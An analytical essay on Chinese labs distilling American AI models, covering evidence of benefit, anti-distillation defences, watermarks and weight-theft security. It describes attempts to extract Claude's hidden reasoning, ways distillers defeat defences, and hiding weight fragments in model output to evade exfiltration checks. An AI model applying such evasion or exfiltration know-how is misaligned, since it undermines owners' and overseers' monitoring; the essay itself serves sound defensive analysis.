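The agencies infer their view from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale reflects how much a developer wanted the outputs, or how cheap they were, and the controlled experiments give little reason to think that a model's ability rises in proportion to the number of exchanges. To support their view, the agencies would need to show how good the same models would have been without American outputs. Neither they nor the developers' side tries to do this, and the developers' engineers have an obvious reason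 to credit their own work.

In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, conceded that distilled copies don't reproduce the full capabilities of the American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Wildeford and Bearman, who want sanctions on the companies involved, also call the size of the transfer "unclear and disputed" and say that Chinese developers make real advances of their own.

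Lambert's analysis in Interconnects is the most careful public attempt to estimate from the number of exchanges how much the developers gained, though later figures change part of it. Lambert estimated that the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns had yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. The fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 held 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thought ten times as many would be reasonable. Lambert therefore concluded that those two campaigns could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training, but considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible.

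On the same assumption, DeepSeek's two weeks in July would have produced between 120 and 300 billion tokens. That is about as much as the two campaigns Lambert had taken seriously, though in February Lambert had used DeepSeek as an example of a campaign too small to matter. Whatever distillation contributed before 2026, the material available for it grew sharply during the year. Anthropic's September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total.

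But Lambert's main doubts don't depend on volume. One is that a teacher's outputs sometimes make a student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict, so using them well is a research problem. Another is that the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the student has to generate its own attempts. Lambert concluded that distillation wasn't a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' post-training, and that nobody could easily measure its effect in months of lag behind the American models. Lambert builds open models that rely on distillation and has reason to worry about a crackdown, but these doubts are technical and match the experiments.

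In response to the first doubt, Anthropic says its own research found significant gains in coding, agent tasks and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. If that is right, the distillers had more than enough material. But Anthropic hasn't published the tests, so nobody else can tell how large the gains were, or whether a student model already near the frontier would have gained as much.

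The distillers' behaviour also suggests that distillation was worth doing. MiniMax redirected its traffic to a newer teacher within a day. Alibaba moved to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned the first. Moonshot and DeepSeek put their own customers' confidential data at risk. People don't usually go to this much trouble for something they believe is useless, and the engineers involved could see their own test results. But the outputs were cheap compared with the rest of a frontier developer's budget, so even a moderate gain would have justified the effort. The behaviour therefore doesn't show whether distillation was central to the developers' models or a helpful supplement.

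Some of the help Chinese developers got from American models wasn't distillation. Alibaba used Claude for work on its training environments and research into model design, and SenseTime had it write the distillation software and monitor training runs. MiniMax used Claude Code for everyday programming. An engineer who works faster because of Claude makes the next Qwen better even if none of Claude's answers enter the training data. If the agencies count all of this as "distillation", their disagreement with the developers may be partly about what the word means.

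### Does a bigger campaign go with a better model?

The February figures show no sign that the companies that distilled the most have the best models. One might expect that pattern if distillation were the main source of these models' ability. MiniMax's count was nearly 90 times DeepSeek's, yet TechInformed reported that all three accused companies had models in the top 15 on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company.

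That is a weak test, and distillation could matter a great deal without passing it. The counts cover only Claude, while the agencies accuse DeepSeek of using GPT, Gemini and Grok as well. They also cover only the traffic that Anthropic detected and correctly attributed, so a developer that hid its traffic well would appear to have distilled less than it did. A company with a strong base model can get more from each exchange. Companies that have fallen behind also have more reason to collect exchanges, which could even make large campaigns go with weaker models. Finally, a model already on the leaderboard in February could not have learned from data that its developer was still collecting, and Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

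The September figures aren't much better for this purpose. Alibaba's daily average was about eight times Z.ai's and about 80 times Xiaomi's, but the averages cover different periods, and these companies release many models of different sizes.

If Moonshot and DeepSeek answered some customers with Claude's output, part of what those customers admired in Kimi or DeepSeek came from Claude. Tests run through the companies' own services could be affected in the same way if their requests were among those relayed. Testers can avoid this by running published weights on their own machines, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

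### What happened when the defences improved

Events in late 2026 came closer to an experiment on how much Chinese developers relied on distillation. Over the summer and autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI made their models harder to distil. Then on 19 November the US rule on rented chips cut into the other resource that Chinese developers were getting from abroad. If distillation was the core of their strategy, the first change should have hurt them badly even before the second arrived. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios, the science adviser, had predicted something like this in April. He argued that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as methods of detecting and preventing distillation improved.

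At first the distillers seem to have simply switched to other models. Anthropic says Z.ai tried to collect cyber skills from Fable, gave up when the model's safeguards spoiled the results, and moved to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, which Z.ai's employees thought were less protected. In late October The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had turned to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in early September. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) relays The Information's report, which cited people with direct knowledge, that both companies had relied heavily on Astra's outputs for their latest models. These were DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017, released on 17 October, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released a few days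 later.

IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) dates the switch to a new teacher model to after Anthropic tightened its safeguards, and notes that no public technical evidence supports the claims. If they are true, DeepSeek finished training a student on the new teacher's outputs within about six weeks. That is too short to pretrain a large model, so DeepSeek would have had to use the outputs to post-train a base model it already had. The switch would also mean that one company's defences achieve little while a comparable teacher remains easier to use.

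The first sign of a delay came in late November. Two people familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so by 26 November. One of them said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. The same person said that Z.ai had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but that the new chip restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

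Moonshot's major releases usually come about six months apart, and the company expects that interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. This forecast is about losing access to chips, which hadn't happened yet, and is not evidence about defences against distillation. It is easy to misread because the two companies' troubles appeared in the same article, under a headline that mentions both causes.

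Taken at face value, the accounts roughly separate the effect of better defences from that of losing chips. Defences played a role only in Z.ai's slip from November to the end of December, so they account for some fraction of that month or so. Z.ai's further slip into 2027, perhaps three months, would be due to chips, as would Moonshot's extra six months or more. By this reckoning, losing chips delays a developer several times as long as facing better defences.

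This result agrees in direction with the chip-hour estimates, but the sizes of the effects are uncertain because they come from one or two anonymous people and part of the chip effect is a prediction. Employees may also find it more comfortable to blame Washington and Anthropic than their own planning.

The dates don't clearly separate the two causes either. Nvidia was already making its cloud partners limit Chinese customers before the rule took effect, so limited access to chips may have contributed to the missed November date. GLM-5.5 is also about four times the size of the model behind GLM-5.4, and a jump that large could delay any developer.

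On 23 November, while its flagship was late, Z.ai also released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models with 2 to 3 trillion weights thanks to a new design. A company that depended entirely on the outputs of American models would have struggled to do that. But GLM-5.4 could have learned from exchanges that Z.ai collected before the defences improved, since banning an account doesn't delete the exchanges already saved. If these companies are relying on old data for now, the effect of the defences should grow over the next few releases, provided that the companies don't find another model that is easier to distil.

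The two losses also make each other worse. Better defences against distillation would have left Z.ai needing more computing power just as it became harder to rent, so some of the delay may have come from both causes together.

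## Tests of defences against unauthorised distillation

A customer and a distiller who ask a model the same question normally get the same kind of answer, and an answer good enough to help the customer is usually good enough to help train a student model. A defence therefore has to exploit some difference between the two: who they are, how much they ask for, how much of the model's reasoning they need, or what they do with the answers. Companies restrict access, hide part of the reasoning, alter the output so that a student learns less from it, or mark the output so that they can later recognise a student trained on it.

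Some outputs leave little room for these defences. A coding agent's commands must reach the customer's computer to have any effect. When a customer asks whether a program is correct, the answer is only yes or no, and a wrong answer is useless.

### Who gets access

The resellers that supplied the accused developers belong to a larger grey market. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes how this market gets Chinese customers past phone, payment and identity checks, sometimes at 70–90% below the official price. University professors, students, developers and hobbyists also pay for it, so it would probably survive even if every distiller left. Uren expects it to adapt to anything short of an outright ban. Export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models came close to a ban in June 2026, but they worked only by shutting out nearly everyone.

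The other way to control access is to spot distillers by their behaviour. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to look for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, and traffic on the scale of a large business. They also want model companies, cloud platforms and aggregators to share what they find with each other.

A start-up that opens an account to process a backlog of documents could show all three signs. Even a good detector would wrongly flag many honest customers, because they far outnumber distillers. Suppose a company has a million accounts, of which distillers run 5,000. A detector that flags 90% of the distillers' accounts and 1% of the rest would flag 4,500 accounts run by distillers and 9,950 run by honest customers.

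### What the customer sees

Distillers want the full reasoning trace, but most customers don't need it, so hiding it is an obvious defence. Claude returns a summary and a coded reference that Anthropic's servers use to look up the full trace when the conversation continues. OpenAI also shows summaries.

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) lists other restrictions. Many companies have stopped returning token probabilities. Anthropic stopped letting customers write the opening words of Claude's reply, starting with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Honest developers had used that feature to keep replies in a fixed format.

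Hiding the teacher's reasoning makes some skills harder to distil. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine versions of various defences, with Qwen3-14B as the teacher and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student. A student trained on the undefended teacher's outputs solved 67.8% of a set of competition mathematics problems, while one trained without the reasoning solved 31.4%. Removing the reasoning did not make the student worse at programming, presumably because a finished program already contains most of what the student needs. Paraphrasing the teacher's answers had little effect, and corrupting the training data mainly made the student less fluent in conversation.

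Part of the drop in mathematics may occur because training on bare answers teaches a student to answer without writing out steps. A distiller could use another source to teach the student to write them out again, so the drop probably overstates how much mathematical ability the defence protected.

Showing users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full trace protects only partially against distillation. Allouah and colleagues compared training on full reasoning traces, summaries and bare answers from commercial models. Summaries still improved the student model, though less than full traces did, and bare answers were generally the least useful.

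Anthropic describes a real case in which a developer sent more than 12,000 test requests, each a different attempt to obtain Claude's hidden reasoning. Claude's defences stopped the vast majority, but the developer built a larger campaign on the few that succeeded. Blocking most attempts gives little protection if an attacker can repeat a successful one millions of times.

Fable's safeguards made Z.ai stop trying to distil cyber skills from it, but Z.ai then turned to less protected models. One insider partly blamed defences for the delay to Z.ai's next flagship model, which suggests that such defences can still slow a distiller.

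### Antidistillation sampling

An owner could show the model's reasoning instead of hiding it, but in a form that trains a student model poorly. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) propose doing this one token at a time. At each step the teacher usually has several acceptable next tokens, and the method favours those that would most reduce the performance of a student trained on them.

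The owner doesn't know what model the distiller will train, so it uses a stand-in, the proxy. Write θ for the proxy's weights, q(y) for the probability it gives to a possible next token y, and ℓ(θ) for its loss on a set of problems whose solution the owner wants to protect. One small training step on y, of size η, moves the weights to θ + η∇log q(y). The harm this does is:

Δ(y) = ℓ(θ + η∇log q(y)) − ℓ(θ)

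If p(y) is the teacher's own probability and T the temperature, the altered teacher picks y with a probability proportional to:

exp(log p(y)/T + λΔ(y))

The number λ sets the strength of the defence, and λ = 0 leaves the teacher unchanged. Suppose that at temperature 1 the teacher assigns probability 0.6 to "so", 0.3 to "thus" and 0.1 to everything else. If λΔ is −0.5 for "so", +0.5 for "thus" and 0 for the rest, the probabilities become 0.38, 0.52 and 0.10. The sentence means the same with either word, but "thus", which is worse for a student, is now more likely than "so".

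Computing Δ directly would take a separate training step and a separate test for every token in the vocabulary, at every position. Savani and colleagues avoid this with a piece of calculus. For a small step:

Δ(y) ≈ η · ⟨∇ℓ(θ), ∇log q(y)⟩

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is the same whichever of its two parts comes first. So it also measures how fast log q(y) rises when the weights move in the direction that makes the proxy worse at the problems. The owner can therefore make one slightly damaged copy of the proxy in advance, with weights θ + ε∇ℓ(θ) for some tiny ε, and compare the two:

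Δ(y) ∝ [log q(y; θ + ε∇ℓ(θ)) − log q(y; θ)] / ε

If the damaged copy gives a token a higher probability than the original does, training on that token would push a student in the same bad direction. Running each copy once gives the score for every possible token.

The tests used DeepSeek's distilled model with 7 billion weights as the teacher, Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy and Llama-3.2-3B as the student. The proxy and student came from different companies, so the damage carries over to a model the owner didn't plan for.

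Savani's team compared antidistillation sampling with raising the teacher's temperature, which also makes its traces worse. A higher temperature pushed the student below its pre-distillation score only when the teacher's own accuracy fell to 20%, whereas antidistillation sampling did so with the teacher still at 70%. But the unaltered teacher solves about 87% of the GSM8K school maths problems, so customers would get a model that is about 17 points less accurate.

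They would also lose readable reasoning. In one published example, at a setting where the teacher scored 70.8%, the trace for a question about a painter's sales consists mostly of the word "fiber" and an apology for handling only a certain kind of network request. The solution that follows is correct, so the response counts as a success when only accuracy is measured. At a gentler setting, where the teacher scored 82%, the example reads almost normally. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) addresses this problem by treating fluency as a separate requirement, on the grounds that a defence shouldn't work merely by making the text bad.

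### A distiller who adapts

The student in those tests trained on every trace it was given and weighted them all equally, which a real distiller doesn't have to do. Computer security testers have long known that a defence which beats a fixed opponent often fails against one who knows about it. *The Distillation Game*, by Allouah and colleagues, focuses on this problem.

Their game has two players. The owner starts with an original teacher P and releases an altered version R. The distiller then chooses S, the mix of released answers that it effectively trains on, by giving some of them more weight than others. If v(x, y) is how much an answer y to a question x helps the student, the game is:

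min over R, then max over S, of the average of v(x, y) for answers drawn from S

subject to KL(R‖P) ≤ ε and KL(S‖R) ≤ ρ

The first KL divergence stops the owner from ruining the product by changing its answers too much. The second reflects that a distiller can select from the released answers but can't invent new ones. When ε is 0, the owner has to release the original answers and has no defence, so every defence of this kind has to change what customers get.

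For a fixed v, the owner's best reply to the student is:

R(y|x) ∝ P(y|x) · exp(−λv(x, y))

Antidistillation sampling is roughly what this gives when v measures the effect of a training step. Allouah's group tried a cheaper v, the gap between the teacher's log-probability and that of a proxy student Q, on the theory that an answer is worth most to a student where the teacher is confident and the student isn't. The rule then simplifies to a blend of the two models, which they call Product-of-Experts:

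R(y|x) ∝ P(y|x)^(1−γ) · Q(y|x)^γ

If the teacher gives the right digit a probability of 0.90 and a wrong one 0.10, while the proxy gives each 0.50, a blend with γ = 0.65 lowers the right digit's probability to 0.68. The owner only has to run one small extra model and does not need a damaged copy.

The table shows both defences at settings that leave the teacher fairly accurate. A passive student treats all traces alike, while an adaptive student concentrates on the more useful ones.

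| Test and defence | Teacher's score | Passive student | Adaptive student | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87.2% | about 57% | 56.7% | 1× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82.1% | 34% | 51.5% | 2.93× |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 81.6% | 39% | 49.5% | 1.64× |
| MATH, none | 61.8% | 15.2% | 15.3% | 1× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61.2% | 9.0% | 13.5% | 3.85× |
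| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60.1% | 9.0% | 12.9% | 2.33× |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowers the passive student's score by 23 points and the teacher's by 5. The adaptive student loses only 5 points, so the defence harms the customer about as much as the distiller. Product-of-Experts does slightly better against the adaptive student, which loses 7 points while the teacher loses about 6, but the difference between the two defences is within the margin of error. On MATH, the teacher loses less, but the student had learned little to begin with.

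The efficient defence's main advantage is therefore speed. It adds 64% to the time needed to generate an answer on GSM8K, while antidistillation sampling nearly triples that time. A Claude model that graded how easily a reader could check each step of the reasoning also gave more of the efficient defence's traces high marks, and a human who rated 30 of the traces mostly agreed with the grades.

Antidistillation sampling also needs careful calibration. Replacing the proxy with a smaller model from the same family, while leaving the sampling strength unchanged, cut the teacher's accuracy to 21%. Retuning the strength restored it to 82%.

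If anything, these results overstate how well the defences work, because the adaptive student only chose among traces it already had. Libon and colleagues studied antidistillation sampling with the same three models and varied how many requests the distiller could make and which features of the interface it could use. With the defence in place, the student lost about 40% of its accuracy under the original assumptions, but only a few percent under others. They point out that an honest customer who needs a right answer will ask again when the altered teacher gets one wrong. A usage limit high enough to allow these repeat requests gives a distiller the same number of requests.

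*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that defences against distillation easily break when the student is then trained with reinforcement learning, though its experiments on antidistillation sampling used a student of only 0.5 billion weights. Any developer trying to reach the frontier would do reinforcement learning anyway, so a defence that fails at that stage would fail against the companies it was meant to stop.

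All these tests use small models, and most use mathematics problems. A frontier company might do better with a proxy closer to the real student, or worse because it has to protect thousands of skills at once. I see little evidence here that altering text will become a strong defence.

### Rewriting the reasoning

Another approach lets the teacher reason normally, then has a model rewrite the trace before anyone sees it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports results that look far better than those above. On GSM8K, the best version lowered the student's score from 57.7% to 8.6%, while the teacher's rose from 88.8% to 91.6%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, students' scores fell to about 10%, close to random guessing. Swapping 30 individual tokens in a trace had much less effect.

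Allouah and colleagues then looked at the rewritten traces the project had published for GSM8K. The median length had dropped from 240 words to 2, and 72% of the traces had at most five words. A student trained on these is close to one trained on bare answers, so this version of the defence amounts to hiding the reasoning. That may be a good choice, but it doesn't let an owner show useful reasoning while protecting it.

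*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tries to keep the trace readable by altering only the few passages that matter most for the answer, and it also aims to make the changes hard to detect. But if a distiller can't detect the changes, a customer can't either, and the changes would be in the most important steps.

### Marks that survive distillation

A watermark leaves a statistical trace in the student that the owner can look for later, but it doesn't stop the student from learning. In the standard scheme, a secret key and the last few tokens determine which half of the vocabulary is "green" for each new token. The teacher slightly favours green tokens. A student trained on enough of this text picks up a faint version of the same preference, which looks random to anyone without the key.

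To test a suspect, the owner shows it n pieces of text and measures g, the average probability it gives to green tokens. An unrelated model should give them about half. If g is higher, the chance of so large an excess in an unrelated model is at most:

exp(−2n(g − 0.5)²)

For a suspect with g = 0.52, this is 0.45 after 1,000 pieces of text, which is too high to count as evidence, and 0.0003 after 10,000.

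Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, strengthen the mark with the mathematics of antidistillation sampling. Their teacher most strongly favours the green tokens that a proxy student would already be likely to write, since training on these shifts the student's preferences most. They trained 100 students on marked text and 100 on unmarked text. In the most realistic case, where the owner can see only the student's text and has guessed wrong about its design, the new method identified 55% of the marked students without a false alarm, compared with 24% for the older scheme.

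That is a clear improvement, but at this strength the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K was only 67%. A company that wanted to keep its customers would have to use a weaker mark and catch fewer student models. The mark also becomes harder to detect when only part of the training data carries it, which is likely in practice. Xu and colleagues expect owners to mark only the traffic they suspect, and a developer may mix several teachers' outputs with its own data.

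Headline figures can understate the risk of false alarms. A test that gives no false alarms in 100 trials could still have a true rate of up to about 3%. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) acknowledges the same problem with a different watermark. None of ten clean models set it off, which shows only that the true rate is probably below 26%. One of its keys flagged 18 of 30 clean models, even though the guarantee held on average over many keys. The formula above also assumes a randomly chosen key, so before accusing anyone, an owner should test its own key on models that can't have seen the marked text.

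Some watermarks don't survive distillation. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) tested two kinds in models that control robots, using a detection score where 0.5 is chance. The better-hidden watermark scored 0.504 and 0.508 after distillation. A cruder one, which repeated the same pattern in the same situation, scored between 0.74 and 0.87. A student model can learn only a pattern that repeats, but repetition also makes the pattern easier for others to find.

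Newer work tests watermarks more thoroughly. *Watermark Basins* (2026) covers 1,200 student models of 24 designs and checks the effects of compressing a student or training it further. It sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, which is fine for research but would implicate one innocent model in twenty. *TextSeal* (2026) checks for false alarms on a million unwatermarked Wikipedia passages and finds no meaningful loss of quality in answers to 6,000 questions. Its false-alarm tests are for detecting watermarked text, which is easier than detecting a student trained on that text.

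Even an imperfect watermark could let outsiders check the accusations against Chinese developers. Several of the accused developers publish their models' weights, so an independent laboratory with the key could run and repeat the test itself.

### What the defences cost everyone else

Hiding a model's reasoning makes it harder for customers to see where an answer went wrong and for researchers to study how the model reaches its conclusions. Access controls most affect people with unusual patterns of use, including outside evaluators. Evaluators' use could look a lot like distillation to a detector, because they often send thousands of similar questions from a new account and want to see as much reasoning as possible.

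This makes one recommendation from the NSA, CISA and FBI troubling. They advise companies to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers, to make distillation less worthwhile. The advice has some logic, because altering only suspects' responses spares most customers the loss of accuracy in the tests above, and a distiller who doesn't notice the change may waste a whole training run.

But everyone the detector flags by mistake would also get altered answers, and in the example above they made up more than two thirds of those flagged. An engineer could get faulty code and have no reason to suspect the company that sold it. If the company had quietly weakened a model's answers, an evaluator could report that the model lacks a dangerous ability it actually has. Altered answers would also have reached the customers whose requests Moonshot and DeepSeek relayed to Claude.

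Companies already use some defences without announcing them. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which showed that the company was adding descriptions of made-up tools to some sessions to defend against distillation. They also warn that a defence nobody has tested against a capable opponent can be worse than none, because companies and governments will rely on it.

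An honest customer can object to a visible measure, such as a lower usage limit or a request for identification. The argument for secrecy is that a visible measure also alerts distillers, who can then change accounts. But the agencies report that Chinese developers run elaborate quality checks to detect countermeasures. If so, distillers are better able to notice altered answers than an ordinary customer, who asks a question once and trusts the reply.

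## Copying outputs compared with stealing weights: threat analysis and law

Altering or hiding a model's answers does not protect its weights, which the owner has to guard like any other secret file. The value of guarding them depends partly on how much more a thief would gain than a competitor who only buys answers.

### What it takes to steal weights

The usual threat model comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report by the American research institute RAND. It describes 38 ways to get at a model's weights, including stolen passwords, bribed employees and hardware tampered with before delivery, and sorts attackers into five classes.

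| Class | Typical attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunist | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top state agency, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

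Each class of attacker has a matching security level, so a company at level 3 can probably stop classes 1 to 3. RAND's advice for the lower levels is mostly careful ordinary practice, such as keeping few copies of the weights and giving few people access to them. RAND judged that level 5 was not yet possible, and that companies would need help from the national security agencies to reach it.

Companies have since written commitments that follow this scheme. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's levels to describe the protections it recommends. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it would require two people to approve access to weights and would limit how fast data could leave the systems holding them. These measures were meant to protect against most attackers, but not against states that specifically target the company.

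The US government now treats both copying outputs and stealing weights as its concern. A presidential memo from June 2026 tells the Defense Secretary and the NSA director to work with companies to keep advanced models from being stolen, copied or compromised (Government Executive, 2026). The House of Representatives also added an assessment of AI data-centre security against state espionage to its annual defence bill, along with voluntary guidance on insider threats for the Pentagon's AI contractors (House Republican Cloakroom, *H.R. 8800*). The House passed the bill by 219 votes to 206 in July, while the Senate was stalled on its own version (MeriTalk, 2026).

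RAND's scale fits distillation poorly because a distiller doesn't have to defeat the company's security. Alibaba's campaign may have cost as much as a class 4 operation, or several times more, but it needed accounts and resellers rather than a hundred skilled intruders.

### The two routes compared

| | Copying outputs | Stealing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Customer accounts, often through resellers | A break-in, an insider or a compromised supplier |
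| What the copier gets | Text about whatever it asked | The whole model |
| Hardware needed | Enough to train and run a student of any chosen size | Enough to hold and run the original |
| Detection | Millions of visible requests that resemble ordinary use | A few events that may go unnoticed |
| Cutting off access | The owner can ban accounts but can't recall saved answers | The owner can't disable the copy, but the thief gets no later versions |
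| Safeguards | Filters stay behind, and refusals pass only if the training data teach them | Filters stay behind, and refusals arrive intact but removable |
| Unreleased models | Out of reach | Within reach |

A victim has many chances to notice a distillation campaign, but perhaps only one to notice a theft of weights. Noticing a campaign doesn't end it, though. When Anthropic banned fraudulent accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. If a distiller publishes its student model's weights, other companies can also learn from that model without using the original teacher model. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites an analysis of this second-hand spread within China, which restrictions on particular companies can't easily stop.

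A thief gets only one version of a model, which becomes outdated. Just Security puts the average gap between Chinese and American frontier models since 2023 at about seven months. If a Chinese company stole today's best American model and did not develop it further, its competitors might catch up in about that time. A company that could train the stolen weights further could keep its advantage for longer.

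Someone who steals a model's weights gets a model that refuses dangerous requests and has to train the refusals away, while a distiller can avoid copying them by leaving refusals out of the outputs it collects. The White House says that distillation lets foreign companies "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models, the Washington Examiner reports, but that description fits weight theft better than distillation.

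### Does distillation make weight security pointless?

Spending heavily to protect a model's weights might seem to achieve little if a competitor can copy most of the model's ability by paying for its answers.

The best argument for this view is that a rival may not need an exact copy. Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, told Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, that China is deliberately staying six to twelve months behind the United States, letting American companies pay for the research and distilling the results for "5 to 10% of the spend". He said China could then invest heavily if the American market faltered, and overtake. No published calculation supports the percentage, and Chinese companies' struggle to get chips suggests that their low spending is not entirely a choice. Still, a model that is several months behind can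 be useful. DeepSeek put V4 about three to six months behind the frontier, according to Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, and companies build products on it anyway. For a company that wants to sell cheap coding help, a distilled model of that quality may serve almost as well as the stolen original.

For other purposes distillation would not be enough, because a student is a partial copy and the parts it lacks may be the ones that matter. The White House conceded this in its April memo, which described distilled models as comparable on select benchmarks, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. In the controlled experiments, small students often closed well under half of the gap with a much stronger teacher. A military hacking unit would care about performance on the hardest tasks, where a student is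 most likely to fall short.

Distillers also can't query a model before its release, and the developer may keep the strongest version for internal use or a few trusted customers. A thief inside the developer's network could steal either. The only attempt Anthropic reported on a model of this class was Z.ai's abandoned one on Fable, so it reported none on Mythos 5. This is weak evidence that restricting access works, because distillers may have gone undetected or found other models good enough.

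Stolen weights are also the best teacher for distillation. Whoever holds them can read the model's hidden reasoning and use any white-box method, without usage limits or the risk of a ban. None of the output-side defences would apply, because the company adds them when it serves the model. Poor security for weights would therefore also make distillation more effective.

The threat from small groups is another reason to guard the weights. A criminal gang can't train a near-frontier student from millions of exchanges, and the model's safeguards would block the gang's most dangerous requests. If the gang had the weights, it could rent chips and remove the model's refusals with a modest amount of fine-tuning.

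So the argument holds only in a narrow form. Weight security does little to stop a well-funded company from approaching the capabilities of models already on sale. It does protect unreleased models, abilities that distillation copies poorly, and the safeguards that keep a capable model from people who couldn't build one.

### What a thief can do without the right chips

Stolen weights are worth less to a thief who can't run them. Running a frontier model takes many chips, and the thief would have to adapt it to their own systems without the owner's help.

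A thief with enough chips to run a few copies, but not enough to serve many users, can distil the stolen model into a smaller one. This swaps the distiller's usual problem for another. A company that buys answers pays money and uses the teacher owner's chips, while a thief gets the answers free but has to generate them. The earlier estimate for 755 billion tokens was 108,000 chip-hours on Huawei's hardware with a model of R1's size. If the stolen model needed five times as much computation per token, the job would take:

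540,000 chip-hours ÷ 384 chips ≈ 1,400 hours, or about two months

A large company or a state could manage that on one of Huawei's 384-chip systems. It would probably also need far fewer tokens, because a model learns more per token from full probabilities than from text. A group with eight chips couldn't load a 3-trillion-weight model without compressing it below 4 bits per weight or keeping most of it in slower memory.

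Export controls therefore reduce the value of stolen weights much more for mass use than for targeted use. A company that wants to replace Claude for millions of customers needs many chips, while an intelligence agency that wants to search one foreign network for software flaws may need only a few dozen.

### Locking weights to particular chips

An owner might try to make the weights file useless on any hardware but the owner's. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) investigates low-overhead ways to do this. One is to change the weights so that the model works at full precision but fails when somebody rounds them to fewer bits. Another ties the model's operation to properties of the chip, such as how many clock cycles an arithmetic operation takes. The model then runs with little slowdown on the owner's hardware, but badly or not at all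 on a thief's.

The lock against rounding would help most against a thief who is short of chips. Without rounding to 4 bits, the thief would need 94 Huawei cards for the 3-trillion-weight model instead of 24. But the thief may soon get around the lock. Xin and colleagues repaired nearly all the damage from ordinary rounding by distilling the original model, which a thief would also have, into the rounded copy. They didn't try this on a model built to resist rounding, which would presumably be harder to repair. Clifford's team aimed only to make unauthorised use inconvenient.

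Encryption offers stronger protection. In confidential computing, a chip proves which program it is running before it receives the key to the weights, and it decrypts them only inside protected memory. Someone who copies the file from a disk gets only scrambled data. A proposed amendment to the defence bill, filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, called for similar prototype clusters that can only run models, prevent anyone from extracting or altering the weights, and verify cryptographically that they execute only authorised work. Such a system still depends on flawless hardware and on the people who control the keys.

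No lock on the weights can stop someone from training a model on the outputs. The locked chip has to return readable text to be useful to customers, and that text works as training data on any machine. Distillation would remain possible even on Hinton's mortal hardware, which ties knowledge to one physical device. A perfect lock would still help the owner, because anyone who wanted to steal the weights would have to distill the model instead, which produces a worse copy and which the owner can observe as it happens.

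### Why small models are harder to guard

The size of a frontier model gives its owner some protection against theft. At 1 gigabit per second, copying the 3-trillion-weight model's 1.5 terabytes out of a network takes 3.3 hours, compared with 108 seconds for the 13.5-gigabyte student. The student would also fit on a cheap memory stick.

Limits on outgoing data, like the ones Anthropic announced, rely on this difference. If no more than one gigabyte of unexplained data could leave a data centre each day, the small file would take two weeks to get out, while the large one would take 1,500 days, or over four years, and be obsolete by then.

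The hard part is deciding which data is unexplained. A service that writes a trillion tokens a day sends out roughly 4 terabytes of text, more than twice the size of the large file. A thief who controlled one of its servers could hide pieces of the weights in that text, for example by using the hidden data to choose between two equally natural words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check in which a trusted machine recomputes answers and looks for tokens that the model would have been unlikely to choose. On a model with 30 billion weights, this check slowed the theft by a factor of more than 200.

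A 200-fold slowdown would stretch the 3.3 hours above to about four weeks, and the 108 seconds to six hours. An alert company might catch someone in four weeks, but six hours fits into one night.

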